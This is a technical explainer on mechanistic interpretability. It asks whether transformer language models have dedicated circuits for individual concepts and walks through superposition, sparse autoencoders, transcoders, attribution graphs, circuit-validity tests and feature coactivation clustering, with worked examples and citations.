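# Do transformers have separate circuits for individual concepts?

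## What would count as a separate circuit for a concept?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every number it computes along the way, but the numbers are unlabeled. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what they mean. One open question in the field is whether a trained transformer handles each concept with its own identifiable set of internal units, called a circuit for that concept.

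In Python, the line `for item in basket:` runs a block of code once for every item in a collection. The line `msg = "wait for results"` also contains the letters "for", but it doesn't repeat anything. When a code model processes the loop, its units might be responding to iteration or only to the letters "for". *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) points out that both possibilities predict the same behaviour on ordinary code. Their predictions differ only where the word appears outside its usual role, in a string, a comment or a variable name.

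Suppose thirty units switch on for every loop and stay off for the string. Whether they count as "the circuit for iteration" depends on what other criteria a circuit must meet, and researchers have used the term with quite different criteria.

### The parts of a transformer

At each token position, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

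Each layer contains an MLP block and attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a "value" vector from the stream at each position, takes a weighted average of those vectors, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream at the current position. The weights determine how much each earlier token contributes.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each result through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's length, and adds the result to the stream. A neuron is one unit inside the block, measured just after the nonlinear function. An MLP output dimension is one coordinate of the vector the block adds to the stream, and in an ordinary model it mixes contributions from many neurons. Wilam uses "neuron" for an MLP output dimension,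 so the counts in *CSP-Atlas* are not directly comparable with neuron counts elsewhere.

The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that write to it. A single MLP layer typically has four neurons for every stream dimension. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions that carry their output by a hundred to one.

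### Why single neurons are hard to read

The most convenient arrangement would be one neuron per concept. Some neurons in image models look like this, such as the well-studied ones that detect curves, but they seem to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a more typical neuron, which fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Part of the explanation is that a model may represent more features, or properties of the input, than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) observes that the features then cannot all have a neuron to themselves.

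In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features share units. This is possible because a feature can be a direction in activation space, and directions need not line up with single units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

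Features interfere with each other when their directions are not perpendicular. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a fully active feature also registers at about 31% strength (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its neighbours. This interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together and the nonlinear function can filter out weak readings.

For the `for` loop, this means that "iteration" may well be a direction to which hundreds of neurons each contribute a little, while the same neurons also contribute to concepts unrelated to loops. A list of neurons that are active on loops would then poorly describe what the model represents. Researchers often address this problem with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the activations from a much larger dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at once. In *Scaling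 Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million directions.

The choice of axes also matters. The nonlinear function in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. An ordinary residual stream has no such preferred axes. If you rotated it and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no general reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to be meaningful.

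### Producing an answer and responding to a concept

Most interpretability researchers use "circuit" to mean the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) formalises this by treating the model as a graph, with its parts as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output. A task is a set of examples with a way of scoring the answers, and a circuit is good to the extent that it reproduces the model's performance on the task.

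*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small circuit that closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. The first MLP block produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it counts as a circuit because it predicts the correct closing mark.

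A concept circuit is the set of units that respond whenever a given concept is present, whatever else varies. Wilam's procedure feeds the model many prompts that share a concept, such as a loop, but otherwise differ, and keeps the units that are active on all of them. This definition doesn't refer to the model's output, so some of the units may drive the prediction and others may only be active at the same time. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) repeats a comparison from neuroscience in which a camera pointed at a car's speedometer shows how fast the car is going but not much about what makes it move.

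The literature does not always distinguish concept circuits from behaviour circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) defines circuits as minimal subnetworks that implement "a target behavior or concept", then warns that a circuit may be tracking accidental cues in the examples instead of the concept. This problem can affect both kinds of circuit, but the ways to address it differ. For a concept circuit, one can add checker prompts, which contain the keyword without the concept, like the string above. For a behaviour circuit, one can also intervene and see whether the behaviour changes.

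### Five tests

There are at least five things one could demand before calling a circuit "dedicated" to a concept.

1. It exists: the extraction procedure returns some units and not an empty set.
2. It is stable: the same units come back when the researcher changes the settings of the procedure or uses a different one.
3. It is consistent: the same units recur across different examples of the same task.
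4. It is specific: the circuit matters for its own task or concept more than for others.
5. Ablating it has the predicted effect: with those units out of action, the model fails at whatever depends on the concept.

Finding units for a concept is weak evidence of a separate circuit, since with a loose enough threshold researchers can find units for almost anything. A stronger requirement is that the circuit be stable, meaning that it stays much the same when researchers use a different sample of examples or change their method or settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes of either kind can produce very different circuits.

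Consistency and specificity come from Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. To measure consistency they extract a separate circuit for every single example, and ask how much of each one consists of units that turn up in at least half of the examples. For specificity they compare the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit with the accuracy it loses when they remove the circuits of other tasks. (Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for something else, namely that the concept is reliably present whenever the feature is active.)

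Ablation means replacing a unit's activation with something uninformative to see what depends on that unit. The simplest replacement is zero. Gao and colleagues instead use the unit's average over the training data, which avoids forcing the unit to a value it may never normally take. A related technique, activation patching, substitutes the unit's value on an altered input. Shi and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where a sensible continuation must be later than 73. Changing 1973 to 1901 leaves the sentence intact but removes the constraint.

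Ablating everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits pass both tests. The second test needs a control, because ablating any sizeable piece of a network does some damage. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of parts.

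Not all well-known circuits do well on tests like these. Shi and colleagues tested whether each of six published circuits matches the full model's performance, whether removing it removes the ability, and whether all its edges are necessary. Two circuits that engineers had written into a network by hand met all three criteria. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers, the best met two criteria and a couple met none, although all four did far better than random subnetworks.

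Units can pass one of the five tests and fail the next. For example, the thirty units from the start might respond to any line that ends in a colon. They would then exist, fire strongly enough to survive any reasonable threshold, and recur in every example of a loop. They would even stay silent on the checker prompt, because `msg = "wait for results"` doesn't end in a colon. But `if` and `def` lines would also activate them, so they wouldn't be specific to iteration. Ablating them might also have no effect on how the model handles loops, if other units carry the same information.

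Li and Subramani found real cases of this kind in their experiments. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, while circuits made of single neurons were mostly specific but not consistent. On a Boolean logic task, the circuit of heads and blocks recurred reliably across examples, but removing it did little more harm than removing a random set of components.

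### Measuring overlap

Several of these tests come down to comparing two sets of units, and the usual measure is the Jaccard index. It is the number of units the two sets share, divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Two circuits of 10 units each that share 4 have 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 distinct units between them, so their index is 4/16 = 0.25.

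The index is also 0.25 (10/40) when a circuit of 10 units lies wholly inside a circuit of 40. Because the index doesn't distinguish these two cases, *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) also reports the overlap divided by the size of the smaller set, which is 0.4 in the earlier example and 1 in this one.

The index expected by chance also rises with circuit size. Two random sets of 10 units out of 2,048 will almost always share nothing, while two random sets that each contain half of the units will have an index of about 0.33. An index of 0.25 is therefore far above chance for small circuits but below chance for very large ones.

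### Two kinds of modularity and two kinds of sparsity

Finding that a concept has its own circuit does not establish that the network consists of modules, a term with two meanings. Structural modularity means that units connect more densely within groups than between them. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks typically divide into such groups more cleanly than randomly initialised ones. Functional modularity means that different groups do different jobs, so removing one group impairs one job. The standard evidence for functional modularity is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a different part does the opposite. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) adopt this standard from neuroscience in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

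Dividing a network into structural modules may not make each module specialise in a different function. Béna and Goodman built networks from two densely wired modules of 25 neurons each, gave each module its own handwritten digit to recognise, and varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules. For these networks, the usual score for structural modularity is Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which rises from 0 when the modules are fully connected towards 0.5 as the connections between them are removed. Even with Q above 0.4, which means fewer than about one in nine of the possible cross-connections, the modules specialised only weakly. They had to be almost completely separate before each handled only its own digit.

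A network can also separate functions by subspaces (sets of directions that cut across the units) rather than by groups of units. Saha and colleagues found that removing subspaces separated two tasks in small recurrent networks, while removing groups of units did not. A search only for groups of units would miss such modules.

A clean dissociation also doesn't mean that each function has only one module. Csordás and colleagues trained a recurrent network to perform two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs. When they deleted the weights it needed for the first sum, accuracy on that sum fell to 2%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 100%. The network was using two independent sets of weights for the same operation.

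Weight sparsity means that most of a model's weights are exactly zero, so each unit has only a few connections. Activation sparsity means that most units are inactive on any one input. Neither implies the other, since a unit with three incoming connections can still fire on every token. Gao and colleagues impose both. In their sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, compared with 1 in 4 activations. They apply the activation limit to what each part of the model reads from and writes to the residual stream, not to the stream itself.

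In a weight-sparse model, unlike an ordinary one, the stream's coordinates also differ from other directions, because rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero. This makes it more reasonable to look for concepts in single coordinates. Researchers also hope weight sparsity will make individual weights easier to interpret, which is hard because one weight can contribute differently to many circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) presents weight-sparse training as a way to address this, since the few weights that remain nonzero form compact, readable circuits.

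## How do sparse dictionaries turn activations into circuits?

If a concept such as iteration is a direction to which hundreds of neurons contribute, researchers need to find that direction before they can put it in a circuit. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do this by learning a dictionary of directions, called features. Researchers then have to work out which features affect the model's output and how the features affect each other.

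### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a vector of activations into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original vector. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version like this:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

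x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the vector of activations, z is the list of feature activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to how active their features are. The b terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

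L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations times λ, a number the researcher picks. A larger λ gives sparser activations and a worse reconstruction.

Suppose that two neurons in a code model both respond to loops and to strings. A loop sets them to (4, 3) and a string sets them to (3, 4), so neither neuron is much use as a detector. But a dictionary can contain the direction (0.8, 0.6) for loops and (0.6, 0.8) for strings. With the offsets at zero, the following encoder recovers the two features from the neurons n₁ and n₂:

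loop = ReLU((20n₁ − 15n₂) / 7)

string = ReLU((20n₂ − 15n₁) / 7)

For a loop, the loop feature is (80 − 45)/7 = 5 and the string feature is (60 − 60)/7 = 0, so the decoder returns 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). If a loop runs over the characters of a string and the two patterns add up to (7, 7), both features are 5.

Reconstruction error alone wouldn't lead training to this dictionary. Two directions that simply copy the neurons, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstruct every input perfectly too. The penalty breaks the tie. For a loop, the copied neurons have activations of 4 and 3, which cost 7λ, while the loop feature costs only 5λ. (This works only if all directions have the same length. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty with tiny activations and very long directions.)

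A dictionary with a third direction halfway between the two could represent a loop over a string with one feature at about 9.9, which incurs a slightly smaller sparsity penalty than two features at 5. A larger dictionary might therefore have a separate feature for loops over strings, even though the model hasn't changed.

The L1 penalty also shrinks every activation. In the example, the loop activation that minimises the loss is 5 − λ/2, not 5. One alternative is TopK, which keeps the k largest feature activations for each input, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the same rule to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than k features and others fewer. After training, a function called JumpReLU replaces the batch rule. It sets activations below a fixed threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

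Even a large dictionary can miss information that the model uses. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real stream. GPT-4's predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares how much the reconstruction worsens predictions with how much setting the stream to zero does. But zeroing the stream worsens predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

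They also warn against treating reconstruction and sparsity as the goal. An infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every possible input and reconstruct each one with a single active feature, but nobody would learn anything from it. A practical problem is dead features, which stop activating during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in their tests, compared with 7% in the 16-million-feature SAE.

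### From features to a circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model with 70 million parameters. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

The method starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (clean) and "The teachers" (corrupted). A score m measures the behaviour. In this example, m = log P("are") − log P("is"), which should be negative for the clean prompt and positive for the corrupted one.

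Next, they rewrite each activation vector as a sum of features plus whatever the SAE missed:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and ε is the error term. Because ε is exactly the difference between the features' sum and the original activation, the model still computes what it did before. The features and errors are now nodes in its computation, so the researchers can intervene on each one. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

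The importance of a node is its indirect effect, meaning the change in m when activation patching gives the node its value from the corrupted prompt. Patching takes a separate run of the model for every node. With so many features that is too slow, so they estimate the effect. The simplest estimate, attribution patching, multiplies the slope of m with respect to the node by the change in the node's activation:

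estimated effect = (∂m/∂a) × (a_corrupted − a_clean)

Say a feature for singular nouns has an activation of 3 on "The teacher" and 0.5 on "The teachers", and m falls by 0.4 for each unit the activation rises. The estimated effect is −0.4 × (0.5 − 3) = 1, a shift towards "are". Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every node at once. The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from 3 to 0.5. Marks and colleagues found that this is usually accurate enough but underestimates effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which take the slope at ten points between the two activations.

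The researchers then average the effects over many prompt pairs and keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value. They use a similar calculation to estimate how much of one node's effect passes through another, and keep the edges that exceed a separate threshold. To label the remaining features, they read the text that activates each one most strongly and check which predictions change when they ablate it.

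### Agreement circuits in Pythia-70M

The agreement prompts came in four types, from simple ones like "The parents" to prompts with a distracting noun in between, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like". To see how well a circuit C does on its own, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to its average value and calculated its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

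M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough for most of the performance. When they used single coordinates of the same vectors instead of features, it took about 1,500 to reach half. (They call these coordinates "neurons", but they include MLP output dimensions and coordinates of the residual stream.)

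The researchers say their comparison with coordinates is unfair because an error term is a whole vector but counts as one node. Leaving out the residual-stream SAE errors badly disrupted the model, while leaving out the attention and MLP errors did less damage. The researchers also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because features in earlier layers tend to respond to specific words that may not occur in the test prompts. The circuit they drew and labelled for "The athlete that the managers like" had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so this readable version covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

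That circuit describes a sensible procedure. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the clause that separates it from the verb. Attention carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where further features promote the right verb form. The circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85% of its features with this one, so these two grammatical constructions do not have largely separate circuits.

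Features were also easier to interpret than coordinates. On a scale from 0 to 100, raters gave features from the agreement circuit an average of 62 and the corresponding coordinates an average of 30. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so a more general group might find both harder to interpret.

A stronger test is whether people can use the labels. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed using gender alone. On a balanced set, its predictions matched profession 62% of the time and gender 87% of the time. They then found a circuit of 67 features, judged by inspection that 55 were unrelated to profession, and ablated those 55. Profession accuracy rose to 88.5% and gender accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance. So the features did roughly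 what their labels suggested, at least in a small model with a simple task.

They also ran the method on thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm had found. What looks like one behaviour may have more than one circuit. For example, in a cluster where the model predicts the word "to", the circuit contained two mechanisms, one for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to".

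### Connections through an MLP block

An edge between two SAE features is hard to interpret if there is an MLP block between them, because each feature may involve many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Researchers can calculate the slope of the later feature with respect to the earlier one on a particular prompt, but the slope will be different on another prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a Polish surname feature that helps activate a later feature. One prompt can show that the connection exists, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether the Polish feature always does.

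Their solution is to replace the MLP block. A transcoder looks like an SAE, but instead of reconstructing its own input x, it learns to predict what the block would output for x:

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

As before, z is the list of feature activations. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which is what it adds to the residual stream. Since the stream only adds things up, a feature i in one layer contributes the following to the input of a feature j in a later layer at the same token position:

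zᵢ × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

The dot product is a fixed number that researchers can compute from the weights, so only zᵢ depends on the prompt. If the dot product is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 4, feature j receives 2. On a prompt that activates feature i half as strongly, feature j receives 1. The formula doesn't cover effects that pass through attention or through other features, which need separate terms.

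The same method works for input tokens. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder vector of one first-layer feature with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. The comparison required no example texts.

Transcoder features seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features.

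### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this approach with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from the residual stream in one layer and can write to the output of the MLP block in that layer and every later one, so a block's predicted output is the sum of contributions from features in its own layer and all earlier layers. This shortens the graphs. An ordinary transcoder showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version had only features in the first layer.

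The researchers trained such transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million features respectively. If all MLP blocks are swapped for the transcoder, the result is what they call a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (They chose prompts that the original completes correctly but without much confidence.)

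Since 50% is not enough to explain a particular answer, a local replacement model is built for each prompt. It fixes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations at their values on that prompt, and adds error terms for the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and all direct effects between features are linear.

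An attribution graph shows these effects. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the possible output tokens. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the weights of all edges into a feature add up to its input. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so an algorithm removes nodes and edges with little direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%.

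A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, and researchers group them by hand into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues asked the model to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it answered "DAG". Three different features were active on the word "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts. All three contributed to the same later features, and for an acronym it matters only that the word starts with D, so the researchers treated the three as one. They also tried to group features automatically, for example by clustering their decoder vectors, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. (Other researchers group features by how often they are active together.)

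A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so researchers test it by intervening on that model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The paths do seem to be separate in the model, but the graph doesn't predict every detail.

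### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues describe the method's limits as of March 2025. The most obvious is reconstruction error, which averaged about 11.5% for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the one on Haiku. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one stops there. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitals and scrambled letters, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. The researchers could see the features for refusal but couldn't trace where they came from.

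The graphs also don't explain attention. They show what information moves from one position to another, given the attention pattern, but not why the model attended there. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended there because the preceding word was "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" back to features on option B, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

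Features can also matter by being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. A graph of active features won't include these inactive features unless the researcher already suspects they are relevant.

Feature splitting, in which the dictionary has many narrow features where one would expect a single general one, may be the most serious limit on using sparse dictionaries to test for separate circuits. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A concept circuit for "say *during*" would therefore be empty, although the model can say it. The features also became narrower as the dictionary grew, so an empty or very small circuit may result from the dictionary rather than the model.

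The transcoder may also reach its outputs differently from the original model. To test this, researchers perturbed both models in the same way and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

### Are neurons sparse enough already?

All of this assumes that circuits made of neurons would be too large to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute that in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They point out that earlier comparisons, including the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used MLP output dimensions, which are less likely than neurons to line up with features, so neurons are a fairer baseline.

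They repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model than Pythia-70M, with 300 prompt pairs for finding each circuit and 40 for testing it. Neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output dimensions with the same performance. They were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits when the researchers estimated effects with integrated gradients, but the gap closed with RelP. This method treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the given prompt, and takes a single slope through the simplified model. About 200 neurons then gave almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the ability. The final tests used the original model, not the simplified one. In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, neurons again did far better than MLP output dimensions and came close to SAE features.

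Arora and colleagues also tested their method on a question that had helped make attribution graphs well known, which asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They manually selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched those in the earlier study of Haiku. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

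Evidence that neurons can also form small circuits weakens one argument for dictionaries, that only their features give small circuits. This evidence comes mainly from one grammatical benchmark, but so did much of the evidence for that argument. Using neurons also avoids extra training and reconstruction error.

Small circuits can still be hard to read. In the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", the most influential neuron at the subject has an automatic description that mentions the token "podem", Portuguese for "they can". Closer inspection showed that the neuron responds to plural subjects in English, with negative activations, and less cleanly to some Spanish and Portuguese verbs. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Ameisen and colleagues had found their features clearly more interpretable than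 neurons, but they selected neurons by how active they were, not by their effect on the output, so the two groups' results are compatible. The case for dictionaries now depends on whether their features are easier to understand and, for transcoders, on connections that hold from one prompt to the next.

The 200 neurons for agreement aren't necessarily a module for agreement. They may be just as important for other tasks, which the experiment didn't test.

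### Choices the analyst has to make

Anyone who extracts a circuit with these methods has to settle at least the following:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Where to read activations | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output or neurons, in one layer or all |
| Dictionary | SAE, transcoder, cross-layer transcoder or none |
| Number of features | From tens of thousands to tens of millions |
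| Sparsity | L1 penalty and λ, TopK or BatchTopK and k, or JumpReLU and its threshold |
| Training | Text, number of tokens, learning rate, random seed, treatment of dead features |
| Prompts | A single prompt, a set of prompts, or clean and corrupted pairs |
| Output score | Difference between two answers, or total for the likeliest tokens |
| Replacement value | Value on the corrupted prompt, average or zero |
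| Estimate of effects | Activation patching, attribution patching, integrated gradients or RelP |
| Combining results | Average over examples or not; token positions separate or added up |
| Fixed parts | Attention patterns and rescaling factors, or neither |
| Error terms | Keep as nodes or leave out |
| Exclusions | Early layers, or units that the researcher removes by hand |
| Size of the circuit | Thresholds for nodes and edges, or a fixed number of each |
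| Interpretation | Labels for features, and groups |
| Interventions | Which layers to change, and by how much |

Some of these settings greatly affect the resulting graph. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues obtained graphs ranging from 27 to 236 nodes by changing only the pruning threshold. The dictionary's size and random seed also matter because they affect which features exist.

The settings for interventions can also make a circuit look better than it is. Ameisen and colleagues tried different ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and Arora and colleagues picked a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group of neurons in the Dallas example. This is a reasonable way to test whether a group can influence the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much the group contributes without intervention.

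## Do dictionary features group into separate components for concepts?

A single dictionary feature is often too narrow to represent a concept. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found no feature common to the "during" prompts. If a concept involves several features, its circuit has to be a group of them. Groups that emerge from the activations would be better evidence of separate circuits than groups made by hand, because researchers can always sort features into groups.

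The simplest way to look for such groups is to check which features tend to be active together (coactivation). In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) took an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often each pair of features was active within the same 256 tokens. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the features into a chosen number of groups. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split roughly into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

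These groups are not due to chance. All five measures of co-occurrence that the researchers tried picked out code and mathematics, and features in the same group had more similar directions than would be expected at random. But each group contains thousands of features and corresponds to a type of document, which is much broader than a concept like iteration.

At a finer scale, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that most SAE features are independent of each other. A small fraction form clusters of features that occur together more often than chance. These clusters shrink as the dictionary grows, so their size depends partly on the SAE.

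### Components from a single prompt

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for groups that match individual concepts, such as China, and relations, such as "capital city of". They get these groups from one short prompt at a time. The prompt for China's capital states the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then ends with "The capital city of China is". The method has five steps:

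1. Run the prompt through Gemma 2 2B with an SAE of 16,384 features on the residual stream of each layer.
2. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token.
3. Draw an edge between two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
4. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, then remove any feature that has no edges left.
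5. Read off the connected components, which are sets of features joined to each other by edges but not to anything outside the set.

Here is a made-up example with five tokens, two layers and six features. The last column shows the share of tokens in the large corpus on which each feature is active.

| Feature | Layer | The | capital | of | China | is | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.1% |
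| B | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.1% |
| D | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3% |
| F | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0.5% |

The correlation between two features x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, is

ρ = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A and C both average 2. Their differences from the average are (−2, −2, −2, 6, 0) and (−2, −2, −2, 7, −1), so ρ = 54/√(48 × 62) ≈ 0.99, and they get an edge. B and D also have a correlation of 0.99. A and E get an edge with a correlation of 0.92, but the 0.87 between A and F is too low. All other pairs between the layers have correlations of 0.04 or below.

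Step 4 removes E because it is active on 3% of the corpus, and F because it has no edges. That leaves two components, {A, C} for China and {B, D} for "capital". With a threshold of 0.85, F would have joined the China component, even though it also responds to "capital".

Two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1. The real prompt has about thirty tokens and mentions China once, so the method can link a feature for the country to one for Asia or one for the word's spelling, as long as each is rare and strong enough. An edge also doesn't mean that one feature influences the next. The residual stream carries earlier outputs forward, so a chain of features through many layers may be the same signal picked up by successive SAEs.

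### Steering with components

Deng and colleagues ablated each component and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Usually two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest. From these, the researchers chose by hand which to use for each concept and relation.

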